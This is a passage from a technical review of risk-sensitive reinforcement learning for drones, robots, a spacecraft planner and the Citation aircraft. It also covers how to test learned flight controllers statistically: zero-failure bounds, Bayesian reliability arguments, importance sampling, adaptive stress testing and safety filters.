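The risk-neutral agent had the lowest average return, even though it was trained to maximise the average. If it had learned perfectly, no other setting could have beaten it on average discounted return. Discounting favours fast flights, which may explain part of the gap, but the critic probably also overvalued routes close to obstacles, and a low α offset this error. Risk aversion could have offset a similar error in the Conservative Citation controllers, which tracked better on average than the risk-neutral ones. When risk aversion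 improves the average, it may be correcting for incomplete learning, so the benefit could shrink with better training.

### Fifteen flights per setting on the real drone

Liu and colleagues then flew the real drone through three layouts of artificial trees, boards and cylinders. A laptop ran the learned policy and sent velocity commands by radio, while a conventional onboard controller kept the drone stable. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position.

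| Agent | Flights without a collision | Average time in each layout (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 0.1 | 15 of 15 | 14.4, 16.7, 21.5 |
| Risk-neutral | 10 of 15 | 10.1, 12.5, none finished |
| Adaptive | 15 of 15 | 12.3, 13.4, 18.0 |

The adaptive drone was 15 to 20 per cent faster than the cautious one. All five collisions happened in the risk-neutral group and none in the adaptive group. If the flights were independent and both groups had the same collision risk, the chance of this would be about 1 in 50. But three of the five collisions happened on repeat flights from the same starting point in the same layout, so the five are weaker evidence than five independent collisions would be.

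Risk aversion also reduced collisions in these real flights, but there were too few to estimate the collision rate precisely. A drone with a 15 per cent chance of colliding on each flight, the adaptive drone's rate in the hardest simulation, would still complete 15 flights without a collision about one time in eleven.

Every agent, adaptive or not, got stuck in the corner of a U-shaped obstacle, probably because such shapes were rare in training. The signal for caution comes from a single critic's quantiles, so, as in the Citation studies, it may not rise in unfamiliar situations.

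### One robot policy for many risk settings

The wheeled robot in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* uses the DSAC variant that takes the risk setting, a CVaR level β, as an input. The researchers drew a new β at random for each training episode. They tested the policy in 500 simulated episodes with a forward-facing sensor and 500 with a sparse all-round sensor.

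| Setting | Collisions per episode, forward sensor | Collisions per episode, all-round sensor | Reward, forward sensor | Reward, all-round sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 404 | 488 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 451 | 512 |
| β = 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 452 | 508 |
| β = 1, risk-neutral | 1.15 | 0.55 | 459 | 505 |
| SAC | 1.76 | 1.62 | 477 | 492 |

Collisions generally fell as β fell, and the most cautious setting earned 12 per cent less reward than the risk-neutral one with the forward sensor and 3 per cent less with the all-round sensor. However, switching from SAC to the risk-neutral distributional policy (β = 1) accounted for more than half of the total reduction in collisions with the forward sensor and three-quarters with the all-round one. The comparison with SAC is imperfect because the policy tested at β = 1 had also been trained with risk-averse settings. Seres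 and colleagues similarly found that risk aversion added little.

The researchers also trained ordinary DSAC policies, each for a single risk setting, as the Citation studies do. They used two risk measures and two sensors, which gives four comparisons between a more cautious policy and a less cautious one. In three of the four, the more cautious policy collided more often. With CVaR and the forward sensor, for example, the more cautious policy (β = 0.25) averaged 1.05 collisions and the less cautious one (β = 0.75) averaged 0.72. Differences between individual training runs may have outweighed the effect of the setting. Flight-control developers therefore cannot assume that retraining with a more cautious setting will produce a safer policy.

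Increasing the collision penalty in a separate risk-neutral method was less effective than lowering β. Doubling the penalty reduced collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 per episode with the all-round sensor, but only from 1.60 to 1.58 with the forward sensor.

On a real 53.7-metre office course, the robot drove once in each direction at each setting. At the more cautious setting, β = 0.25, it had no collisions and took 107 and 114 seconds. At β = 0.75 it had one collision and took 112 and 109 seconds, so the average time was the same. Two settings of another risk measure also produced one collision between them, at the less cautious setting. With only two collisions in eight runs, both would occur at the less cautious settings about one time in five even if the setting had no effect.

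Caution slowed a DSAC policy trained only at β = 0.25, which took 141 and 128 seconds without a collision. SAC finished in 115 and 111 seconds but collided five times.

### Lower variance and lost missions in orbit

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) simulates a spacecraft that inspects up to four satellites in 25 days. An ordinary inspection earns between 1 and 4 points. A high-risk inspection, such as one of a tumbling satellite, earns an extra 2.5 points with probability 0.85 and otherwise loses 8. For a satellite worth 2.5 points, the high-risk inspection averages 3.05 points, so a planner that maximizes only the mean would choose it.

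Abdin's planner scores each choice by its mean return minus λ times the variance of that return. Abdin trained three planners at each value of λ and tested them all on the same 4,000 missions.

| Planner | Mean return | Variance | Missions with a negative return (%) | Satellites inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | 12.9 | 2.99 |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 10.0 | 2.77 |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 7.5 | 2.52 |
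| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | 13.1 | 2.47 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.3 halved the variance and cut the share of losing missions by 42 per cent, but it also cut the mean return by 26 per cent. The most cautious planner had a lower mean return than random choice, though it lost far fewer missions. Unlike with the drone, risk aversion made the mean worse. The risk-neutral planner already achieved 93 per cent of the best possible mean, so risk aversion had little incomplete learning to correct.

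The planner has to keep inspecting while another satellite is within reach, and two of the four satellites start out high-risk, so even a very cautious planner cannot avoid every dangerous inspection.

The problem is small enough for Abdin to check every possible order of visits and find the highest mean return at each level of variance. One of these optimal policies had a variance of 28.3, a third lower than the risk-neutral planner's, but it lost 14.2 per cent of its missions, compared with 12.9 per cent for the risk-neutral planner. Variance across all missions includes differences in how valuable each mission's targets are. A policy can reduce this part of the variance by getting lower returns from missions with valuable targets, without preventing any failures. The learned planner at λ = 0.1 had nearly the same variance but lost only 10.0 per cent of its missions, because it penalised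 uncertainty about what would happen next in the current mission.

A spacecraft can fail one inspection and still finish its mission with a positive return, so an operator worried about damage to a satellite would need to count failed inspections rather than missions with a negative return.

### Collisions and stalls

The drone and robot tests were well suited to risk aversion. Collisions were frequent and carried a large penalty, so they accounted for most of the worst returns. They are also clear events that an observer can record without looking at the reward. In the hardest drone simulation, the risk-neutral agent hit something in 41 of 100 layouts, so collisions would fill the worst tenth of its returns. By contrast, a crash as rare as controller C's barely affects CVaR.

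In attitude tracking, the tester has to define the hazard first. For the Citation, it could be more than half a second at an angle of attack above 12 degrees, which is roughly where the real aircraft stalls. Excessive loads and sustained oscillation of the control surfaces would need separate definitions. Even collisions need some care, because a simple count doesn't distinguish a light touch from a hard impact. The robot's collisions in the less cautious settings were minor.

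The vehicles also differ in how they can act cautiously. A quadcopter can hover and a wheeled robot can stop. On its most cautious setting, the drone avoided some collisions but ran out of time in 24 of 100 layouts. A business jet has to keep moving, and flying too slowly brings it closer to a stall. The learned drone policy only chose velocities while a conventional controller handled stability, whereas the learned policy in the Citation studies has to stabilise the aircraft itself.

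### A Citation controller tested for transfer in simulation

*Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Neumark, 2025) describes a pitch controller prepared for future tests in Delft's Citation II. The controller did not fly, although the thesis has "Sim-to-Real Transfer" in its subtitle. Neumark trained it on a simplified linear model, then tested it in a nonlinear simulator with sensor noise, delays and a slow elevator. The linear model comes from the simulator, which is based on DASMAT, so this test cannot reveal errors that the two models share, such as DASMAT's inaccurate pitching moment. The controller used ordinary SAC, which has no risk-sensitive objective.

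Unlike the RUN-DSAC studies, Neumark measured smoothness, using control activity, the average rate at which the controller changes its elevator command. With the elevator response used in training, a network without memory had a tracking error of 6.6 per cent and a control activity of 0.016 radians per second. When the elevator responded instantly, tracking error improved to 6.2 per cent, so tracking error alone would not have shown that control activity had risen to 9.2 radians per second, 26 times the real elevator's maximum rate.

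A network with memory did much better than one without. In the most realistic test with a sudden pitch command, it had a tracking error of 8.9 per cent and a control activity of 0.098, just inside Neumark's limits of 10 per cent and 0.1. But Neumark selected this policy from the best of ten training runs. With all the sensor and actuator effects included, only two of the ten runs with memory produced a policy within both limits, and none of the ten without memory did. Neumark did not test gusts or near-stall flight. The risk-sensitive Citation controllers also lack memory, so they would need similar tests with delays and realistic actuators before flying.

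### Learning controllers on full-size aircraft

*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 flight trials of a different learning controller on the Citation, in November 2022 and August 2023. The controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft. For roughly the first 20 seconds, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern to estimate the aircraft's response. It then learned to follow commanded pitch or roll rates. It minimised a quadratic cost, with no risk measure.

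Sixteen trials met the design specification and five did not. In two of the first four trials, the controller estimated the response with the wrong sign and gave inverted commands. Other failures involved oscillation or drifting away from level flight. Five of the ten trials that fixed the controller's parameters before the tracking test failed, whereas all eleven with continuous learning passed, including trials with the landing gear down and the flaps extended. The team also improved its test signals and timing as the trials progressed, so continuous learning may not fully explain the difference. Control was not always smooth in the trials that passed, and the response oscillated in the first one.

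*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes extensive safeguards, including tests in simulation, on the flight computer and in the aircraft on the ground. In flight, a certified fly-by-wire system carried out the commands, the controller handled either pitch or roll, not both at once, and engineers could watch live data. The team also searched for the combination of model errors that made the controller perform worst, varying quantities such as elevator effectiveness by up to 10 per cent. That search alone could not have exposed the inverted commands, because they came from the controller's own estimate of the aircraft. The team did not test turbulence, engine failure or handling qualities.

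Machine-learning agents have also flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The US military research agency DARPA (2023) reported that four teams flew their algorithms on it with a safety pilot on board, skipping a planned phase with smaller aircraft. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the pilots could disengage the AI but never had to use the safety switch during practice dogfights. The Air Current reported that the AI flew under tightly constrained conditions, with an automatic safety system monitoring more than 200 limits.

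The flights are therefore stronger evidence for the safety of the whole arrangement than for the safety of the agents alone. The pilots did not use their switch, but the automatic system may still have intervened. That system also helps research, since the Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the team can update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says that the company used reinforcement learning "where appropriate" for its X-62A agents. This description does not show what the agents optimised or whether they used a risk measure.

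A small number of flights can expose common faults and large differences between a simulator and the real aircraft, as the Citation trials did when the inverted commands appeared on the second attempt. A few flights give much less evidence about rare faults. Even with eleven passes in a row, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is 24 per cent, and a fault that affected one trial in a hundred would have had an 81 per cent chance of not appearing in the 21 trials.

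## Measuring safety by test: metrics, sample sizes and rare failures

A few thousand simulated flights could show whether a risk-averse controller stalls half as often as a risk-neutral one. Testing alone would need about three billion hours without a failure to show that either controller fails less than once in a billion hours. The Citation studies have not yet done even the stall comparison, because they scored controllers on tracking error and judged oscillation from plots. Methods that search for failures can find much rarer ones than ordinary simulation can, but their results are only as good as the simulated gusts and aircraft.

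### Measures that do not depend on the reward

A useful hazard measure relies on physical quantities that a flight recorder could store, with thresholds that the tester sets before training. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines most failures this way for a four-legged walking robot. The robot has fallen if its body drops below 15 centimetres or tilts by more than about 74 degrees. It has collided if its body or thigh strikes something with a force above 80 newtons.

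For the Citation, the basic measure would be envelope exceedances per flight hour. More than half a second above a 12-degree angle of attack would count as a stall, and sideslip, bank, airspeed and load would have separate limits. This would catch brief stalls and stalls at the commanded attitude, which have little effect on the nMAE. Because the real Citation tends to recover and stall again, a tester could treat a series of stalls as one event until the angle of attack has stayed below 10 degrees for five seconds, and record the total time above the limit separately.

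Most flights won't include a stall, so measuring the margin to stall, the smallest gap between the angle of attack and the stall angle, gives more information per flight than recording whether the aircraft stalled. Two controllers might both complete 100 flights without stalling, with one never coming closer than 4 degrees to the stall angle and the other coming within 0.3 degrees. The margin is easier to interpret as the speed of the upward gust that would use it up, which is about 1.6 metres per second for each degree at an airspeed of 90 metres per second, and about 1 at 60.

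For oscillation, the tester would measure amplitude and frequency in each flight before averaging. Tracking error cannot replace these measurements, because the Risky controllers tracked worse than the Conservative ones but oscillated less near the stall. Whether the swings grow also matters. If they grow by 20 per cent each cycle, their amplitude doubles about every four cycles, but a test that ended early could still give that controller a better nMAE than a controller with a steady 3-degree offset.

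Actuator activity shows how much the controller moves the control surfaces to achieve its tracking score. Neumark's limit of 0.1 radians per second amounts to about 20,600 degrees of elevator travel per flight hour. The share of time a surface spends at its maximum rate is also worth recording, because the surface lags behind its commands during that time.

Recovery time runs from a gust or failure until the aircraft returns to a safe band around its command and stays there. It can distinguish errors that add equally to the nMAE, such as a 10-degree pitch error that lasts 2 seconds and a 1-degree error that lasts 20 seconds. The tester should also report the flights that never recover, because averaging only the recoveries would make a controller that loses control in the strongest gusts look faster than one that recovers from them slowly.

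Finally, the tester can give each flight a hazard score, such as the seconds spent above the stall angle, and calculate the CVaR of that score. This shows how bad the worst flights are, which a count of exceedances does not. Because a controller could do well on all these measures by not climbing, the tester should also record the altitude gained in steep but achievable climbs.

The test flights also have to vary. With perfect sensors and no turbulence, a trained Citation controller responds identically to the same commands from the same starting condition, so ten repeats provide no more information than one. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a better test design, with 1,000 episodes in each test set. In some episodes, a randomly chosen actuator sticks at a random moment, sometimes at a deflection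 between the values used in training. In others, an actuator flutters for 1 to 10 seconds, a fault absent from training. The study reports the largest path error in each episode as well as the average.

### Isolating the effect of the risk setting

A fair comparison changes only the risk parameter. For the Wang distortion, a developer might train controllers at ξ = 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.5, −1 and −2, with the same reward, inputs, network size, smoothness penalty and number of learning updates. If risk aversion prevents stalls, the stall rate should change fairly steadily across these settings. A rate that jumps up and down between neighbouring settings would suggest that luck in training matters more than the risk parameter.

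Ten training runs per setting can reveal only very large effects. Suppose half of all risk-neutral controllers stall in the pitch-up test, compared with 30 per cent of risk-averse ones. The developer would need to train about 93 controllers of each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The results should include every run. Homola and colleagues note that an earlier SAC study reported only the runs that converged. If one setting produces a usable controller nine times in ten and another only five times in ten, the usable controllers may look equally good, and reporting only those would hide the main difference between the settings.

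An airline would fly only one of these controllers, and choosing the one that stalls least in testing tends to make it look safer than it is. Suppose ten controllers each stall in 5 per cent of flights and the developer tests each of them 100 times. There is a 72 per cent chance that the best one stalls no more than twice, giving a measured rate less than half the true one. The chosen controller therefore needs its own test on new flights, which removes this bias.

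Testing the chosen controllers takes little computation compared with training them. If a risk-neutral controller stalls in 1 per cent of varied 80-second flights and a risk-averse one in 0.5 per cent, about 4,700 flights per controller, or just over 100 simulated hours each, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Flying both through the same gusts, faults and commands would usually make the comparison more precise, and would identify the flights in which only one stalled.

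### What a clean record proves

If a controller fails with probability p on each independent flight, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Flights without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
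| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The last row gives the number of episodes needed to rule out a crash rate as high as that of the hypothetical controller C, which crashes once in 100,000 episodes. At 30 seconds each, 300,000 episodes amount to 2,500 flight hours, which is easy to reach in simulation.

For a constant failure rate λ per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is exp(−λT), so a failure-free test has to last about 3/λ hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. Aviation rules use a figure of one failure per billion hours, which would require 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. One failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, and two raise it to 6.3 billion.

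### Butler and Finelli's argument and the replies

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Its main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

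They then considered three ways around the problem. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

The second is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accepted that this can work for a system that receives one input a month, but a flight control system receives ten or more a second. They also expected that checking the answers would make a test slower than real operation.

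The third is to run several independently written programs and let them vote. If their failures were independent, three programs that each fail on one input in a million would almost never fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing for independence at very low failure rates would take as long as testing the whole system. A vote among learned flight controllers would have the same problem, because controllers trained from different random seeds in one simulator share its errors and might all mishandle the same stall.

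Retraining a learned controller after each failure also resembles the first method, with an added difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a safety-critical program worse by an unlimited amount. Retraining can change how the controller responds in every situation, so earlier flights without failures are weak evidence about the new version.

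Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by a Bayesian route, which treats the unknown failure rate as a matter of belief to update with evidence. Starting from a particular form of complete ignorance, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000. A tester would need a billion failure-free hours to claim a median of a billion hours to the next failure.

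But they still consider the target meaningful despite the difficulty. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The target is not excessive, since each aircraft has many critical systems.

Faster computing has since weakened one part of Butler and Finelli's argument. The Citation policies are tiny networks, and if a simulator ran 100 times faster than real time on each processor core, 10,000 cores would complete 3 billion flight hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the test harness (the software that runs the test) and the oracle (the rule that decides whether each run passed). The Citation's harness includes an aerodynamic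 model that is unreliable in the manoeuvre of interest.

They also reject any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Others had cited their 1993 argument to defend certifying software by good practice without a reliability figure. They disagree, and see an advantage in probability because it can reveal how little reason there is for confidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but expects it to be impractical in others. He also warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

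Another approach is to use evidence from outside the test. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a partial belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Many prior distributions are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) apply the method to autonomous vehicles and allow for the failures that AI systems have in operation.

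A small calculation shows how much this can save. Suppose assessors are 80 per cent confident that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 hours, and want 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000. The least favourable belief puts 80 per cent of the probability at exactly one failure in 100,000 hours and the other 20 per cent just above one in 10,000. After T clean hours, the odds in the controller's favour are

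4 · exp(0.00009 · T)

The odds reach the required 19 to 1 after about 17,300 hours, compared with 30,000 hours without the initial belief. If the claim is one failure per billion hours, and the initial confidence in a rate of one per ten billion is 80 per cent, the test still takes 1.7 billion hours. The initial belief cuts testing by a little over 40 per cent, which is not enough to make a test of that length practical.

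The assumption of independent test runs can also fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually become less confident as good results accumulate. A long run without failures may then indicate that successes come in streaks. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculates the worst-case probability that the software will keep operating without failure, which is closer to what an operator wants to know than an upper limit on its failure rate.

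Flight records may not show whether a brief angle-of-attack exceedance was a real stall, because buffet disturbs the signal near the stall. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) handles uncertain failure types by calculating the confidence for every possible classification and keeping the lowest. If two failures could each be of either type, there are three combinations to check.

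### CVaR from a small number of flights

The 5 per cent CVaR is the average cost over the worst twentieth of flights, and there is a 60 per cent chance that ten flights include none from that twentieth. The usual estimate from ten flights is the cost of the worst one. If costs are normally distributed, that cost is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the true CVaR is 2.06 above it, so the estimate is too favourable even without a long tail. Resampling the ten flights doesn't help, because no resample can contain a flight worse than the worst one flown.

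A confidence bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the tail needs a maximum possible cost. For time above the stall angle in an 80-second flight, the maximum is 80 seconds. Suppose that none of the test flights stalls. The zero-failure formula gives an upper limit p on the share of flights that do, and in the worst case each of those flights spends all 80 seconds stalled. So, when p is at most 0.05,

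CVaR(5%) ≤ 80 · p / 0.05

| Flights without a stall | 95% upper limit on the 5% CVaR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80 seconds |
| 59 | 79 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.8 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.5 seconds |

Ten clean flights therefore provide no information about this CVaR, because its upper limit was already 80 seconds before any testing. A bound of this kind needs at least 59 flights before it can fall below that maximum.

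If some of the flights stall, the tester can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share of flights above any cost exceeds the observed share by no more than about √(1.5/n), where n is the number of flights. To get an upper limit on CVaR, the tester moves that much probability from the lowest-cost flights to the maximum cost. With ten flights, the amount moved is 39 per cent, far more than the 5 per cent tail. It falls below 5 per cent only after about 600 flights, and after 10,000 it is 1.2 per cent, still about a quarter of the tail. Tighter bounds exist, but a handful of flights cannot support a claim about the worst 5 per cent unless the tester assumes a shape for the unobserved part of the tail.

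### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator, then reweights the results to correct for the change. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes the method for systems that act over many time steps.

The tester first writes down a disturbance model, which gives the probability of each gust, sensor error or fault, and a rule for deciding whether a flight has failed. The simulator then draws its disturbances from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which dangerous ones are more likely. Each flight receives a weight:

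w = probability of its disturbances under the disturbance model / their probability under the proposal

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed flights, divided by the total number of flights. This estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the disturbance model can.

Suppose an aircraft stalls whenever an upward gust exceeds 4 metres per second, and gust speeds follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. A stall then happens in about one flight in 31,600. Ordinary simulation would need 3.2 million flights to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10 per cent. If the tester shifts the centre of the bell curve to 4 metres per second, half of the flights stall. To correct for the shift, the tester gives a stall a weight of about 1/3,000 if the gust was 4 metres per second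 and about 1/163,000 if it was 5. With this method, about 450 flights give the same precision.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal misses one kind of failure. Suppose that the aircraft also loses control in downward gusts above 4 metres per second, which doubles the true failure probability. The shifted proposal would almost never produce such a gust, so the test would give about half the true probability, with a misleadingly small standard error. If such a gust did appear, its weight would be at least 26 billion and would dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

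*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) reduces the instability by combining a proposal concentrated on the known failures with a wider one. A simpler precaution is to draw a tenth of the flights from the original disturbance model, which keeps every weight below 10. But only about 45 of the 450 flights would then come from that model, so the test would almost certainly still miss the downward gusts.

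Long flights are harder because their weights are products of more ratios. An 80-second flight in the Citation simulator has 8,000 steps, so with a new disturbance at every step, its weight is the product of 8,000 ratios. If each ratio typically varies by only 5 per cent, the product typically varies by a factor of nearly 90 in either direction, so a few flights dominate the estimate.

Delecki and colleagues address this with a neural network that chooses the proposal distribution at each step based on the current state, so that disturbances are added where they matter. On a simulated inverted pendulum, the network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. It found failures on both sides, whereas 200 ordinary runs produced none. Across four test systems, the method gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods.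 *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guaranteed error bounds for a finite number of samples. These bounds would be more useful to a certification authority than a standard error, which can be misleadingly small.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a controller fail. It trains a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the disturbances. At each step, the agent picks a gust or sensor error, the simulator moves forward, and the controller under test responds. The agent gains reward for causing a failure and loses reward for choosing improbable disturbances. Over many attempts, it learns to cause failures with plausible disturbances.

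The disturbances that cause a failure need not be extreme. Suppose that an aircraft would stall after either a single gust of 4 standard deviations or five consecutive gusts of 1.5 standard deviations each. If the gusts are independent and follow a bell curve, the five-gust sequence has about 11 times the probability density of one 4-standard-deviation gust and four calm steps. A tester who tried only single gusts of increasing strength would miss the five-gust sequence.

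*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports one of the method's main uses in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied prototypes of ACAS X, a system it was developing to warn pilots of an impending collision. The researchers searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft and gave the results to the development team. They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, using a version of the method designed to compare two systems.

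That version would suit the dispute over risk tendency well. A tester could search for the most likely flight in which the risk-averse controller stalls and the risk-neutral one does not, then swap the two and search again. If the first search found only flights with violent gusts and the second found flights with ordinary ones, that would be good evidence for risk aversion. The failures would also show what the risk-averse controller is bad at, which an average over random flights might not.

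Adaptive stress testing does not estimate a failure rate, though. The most likely failure sequence may account for very little of the total probability of failure if thousands of slightly less likely sequences also cause one. Delecki and colleagues add that searches of this kind tend to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored. A poor search may also find no failures even if the system can fail.

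A simpler stress test is to increase one disturbance until the controller fails. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) automates this for drones, using stronger gusts or larger errors in the controller's model of the vehicle. For the Citation, the test could find the weakest gust that causes a stall at each airspeed. This kind of test suits a neural network better than most software. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that ordinary software can fail on an unusual combination of inputs, with no increase in stress beforehand. The Citation policy is a continuous function, so a tiny change in its inputs cannot make the elevator command jump, although the aircraft can still respond abruptly near a stall.

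### A learned walking controller tested in 120,000 runs

He et al. applied importance sampling to a learned controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation. The controller reads 48 numbers about the robot's state and corrects the positions of 12 joints while the robot crosses bumps and hollows up to 10 centimetres high or deep. The test uses ten levels for each of a bump's four properties (forward distance, sideways offset, radius and height), which gives 10,000 possible bumps.

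With every bump equally likely, the controller fails about once in 2,800 runs, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary runs. He and colleagues trained another network to score how risky each bump was and used the scores to choose riskier bumps more often. They mixed in a small uniform component so that every bump remained possible. From 119,990 weighted runs, they estimated a failure probability of 3.58 in 10,000.

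They then trained a specialist controller on risky terrain and used the risk score to switch between it and the original. The combination failed in an estimated 1.47 runs in 10,000, 59 per cent fewer than the original alone. In 119,920 matched runs, 681 failures became successes but 335 successes became failures, which is a good reason to examine matched runs as well as the overall rate. The original controller must have failed at least 681 times in these runs, whereas ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures. The gain in precision is probably smaller than that ratio suggests, because the failures have unequal weights.

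The same study gives a warning about small physical tests. A robot arm put a banana on a plate in 50 weighted trials with each controller. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 6.2 to 16.7) to 3.7 per cent (1.3 to 6.6). He and colleagues report an effective sample size of 12.44, which comes from the formula

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The unequal weights made the 50 trials equivalent to roughly 12 equally weighted ones. The intervals come from resampling the trials, so they cannot account for a heavily weighted failure that did not occur in any of them. The upper limits may therefore be too low.

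A flight tester would also want to change some details of the walking test. The published failure rate combines falls with runs in which the robot got stuck or took too long. The same risk score guided the specialist's training, the switching and the choice of test terrain, so if it wrongly rated some kind of terrain as safe, all three would tend to neglect that terrain. He et al. state that their results are not a safety certification for use around people.

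### Wrong gusts and wrong aerodynamics

The Go2's 10,000 bumps are treated as equally likely for convenience, but their real-world probabilities may be quite different. The probabilities assigned to gusts and faults in a flight test may also differ from the real ones. Delecki and colleagues note that testers usually build the disturbance model from real-world data or expert judgement, and both are most limited for the extreme conditions that cause rare failures.

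Small errors in the model cause large errors in the estimated probabilities of rare events. If the real standard deviation in the gust example is 10 per cent larger than the modelled one, a gust with a modelled probability of 1 in 31,600 is actually about four times as likely, and one with a modelled probability of about one in a billion is about 25 times as likely. Simulating more flights would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. If the model leaves out a condition such as ice, the simulated flights will never include it, however many are run.

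A tester can at least repeat the analysis with stronger gusts, longer gusts and more frequent faults, and report the highest failure rate among the plausible models. If the risk-averse controller stalls less often than the risk-neutral one under every one of these models, the comparison is fairly reliable, even though both stall rates remain uncertain.

The aerodynamic model needs the same treatment. Because DASMAT's pitching moment is inaccurate, even a precise stall rate from that simulator would have little bearing on the real aircraft. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that such an error hides a stall that happens once in 10,000 real flight hours, the expected stall rate is at least one in a million hours, even after billions of simulated hours without a stall. Comparing the simulator with the 34 recorded stalls of the real Citation would then be more useful than simulating another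 billion hours.

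## Mathematical proof and runtime monitors as evidence

A limiter that keeps the angle of attack below the stall angle requires no learning and could have stopped the risk-neutral Citation controller from stalling. Airliners have flown with such limiters since the 1980s. This is a good reason to base the safety case on fixed limits around the learned policy, whatever its risk tendency. But limiters sometimes fail, and the policy's risk tendency may affect how often the aircraft relies on one. A mathematical proof could in principle show that the policy is safe on its own, but a recent proof for a drone, a much simpler vehicle, covers only one second of flight.

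### The case for limits outside the policy

Aviation software rules expect developers to trace each line of code to a requirement, which they cannot do for the weights of a neural network. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose surrounding the network with conventional software that bounds and monitors its output. Their network only finds the runway in camera images, whereas the Citation policy moves the controls directly, so its output would be harder to bound and monitor.

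*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical basis for safety filters, which check each action the policy proposes and replace the unsafe ones. A perfect filter replaces an action only when it would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. The paper proves that with such a filter, no flight fails, even during training, and a policy that earns the highest return with the filter on performs as well as the best safe policy. Risk tendency would then have no effect on safety. By contrast, according to the paper, methods that limit expected cost or CVaR still "permit failures along individual trajectories".

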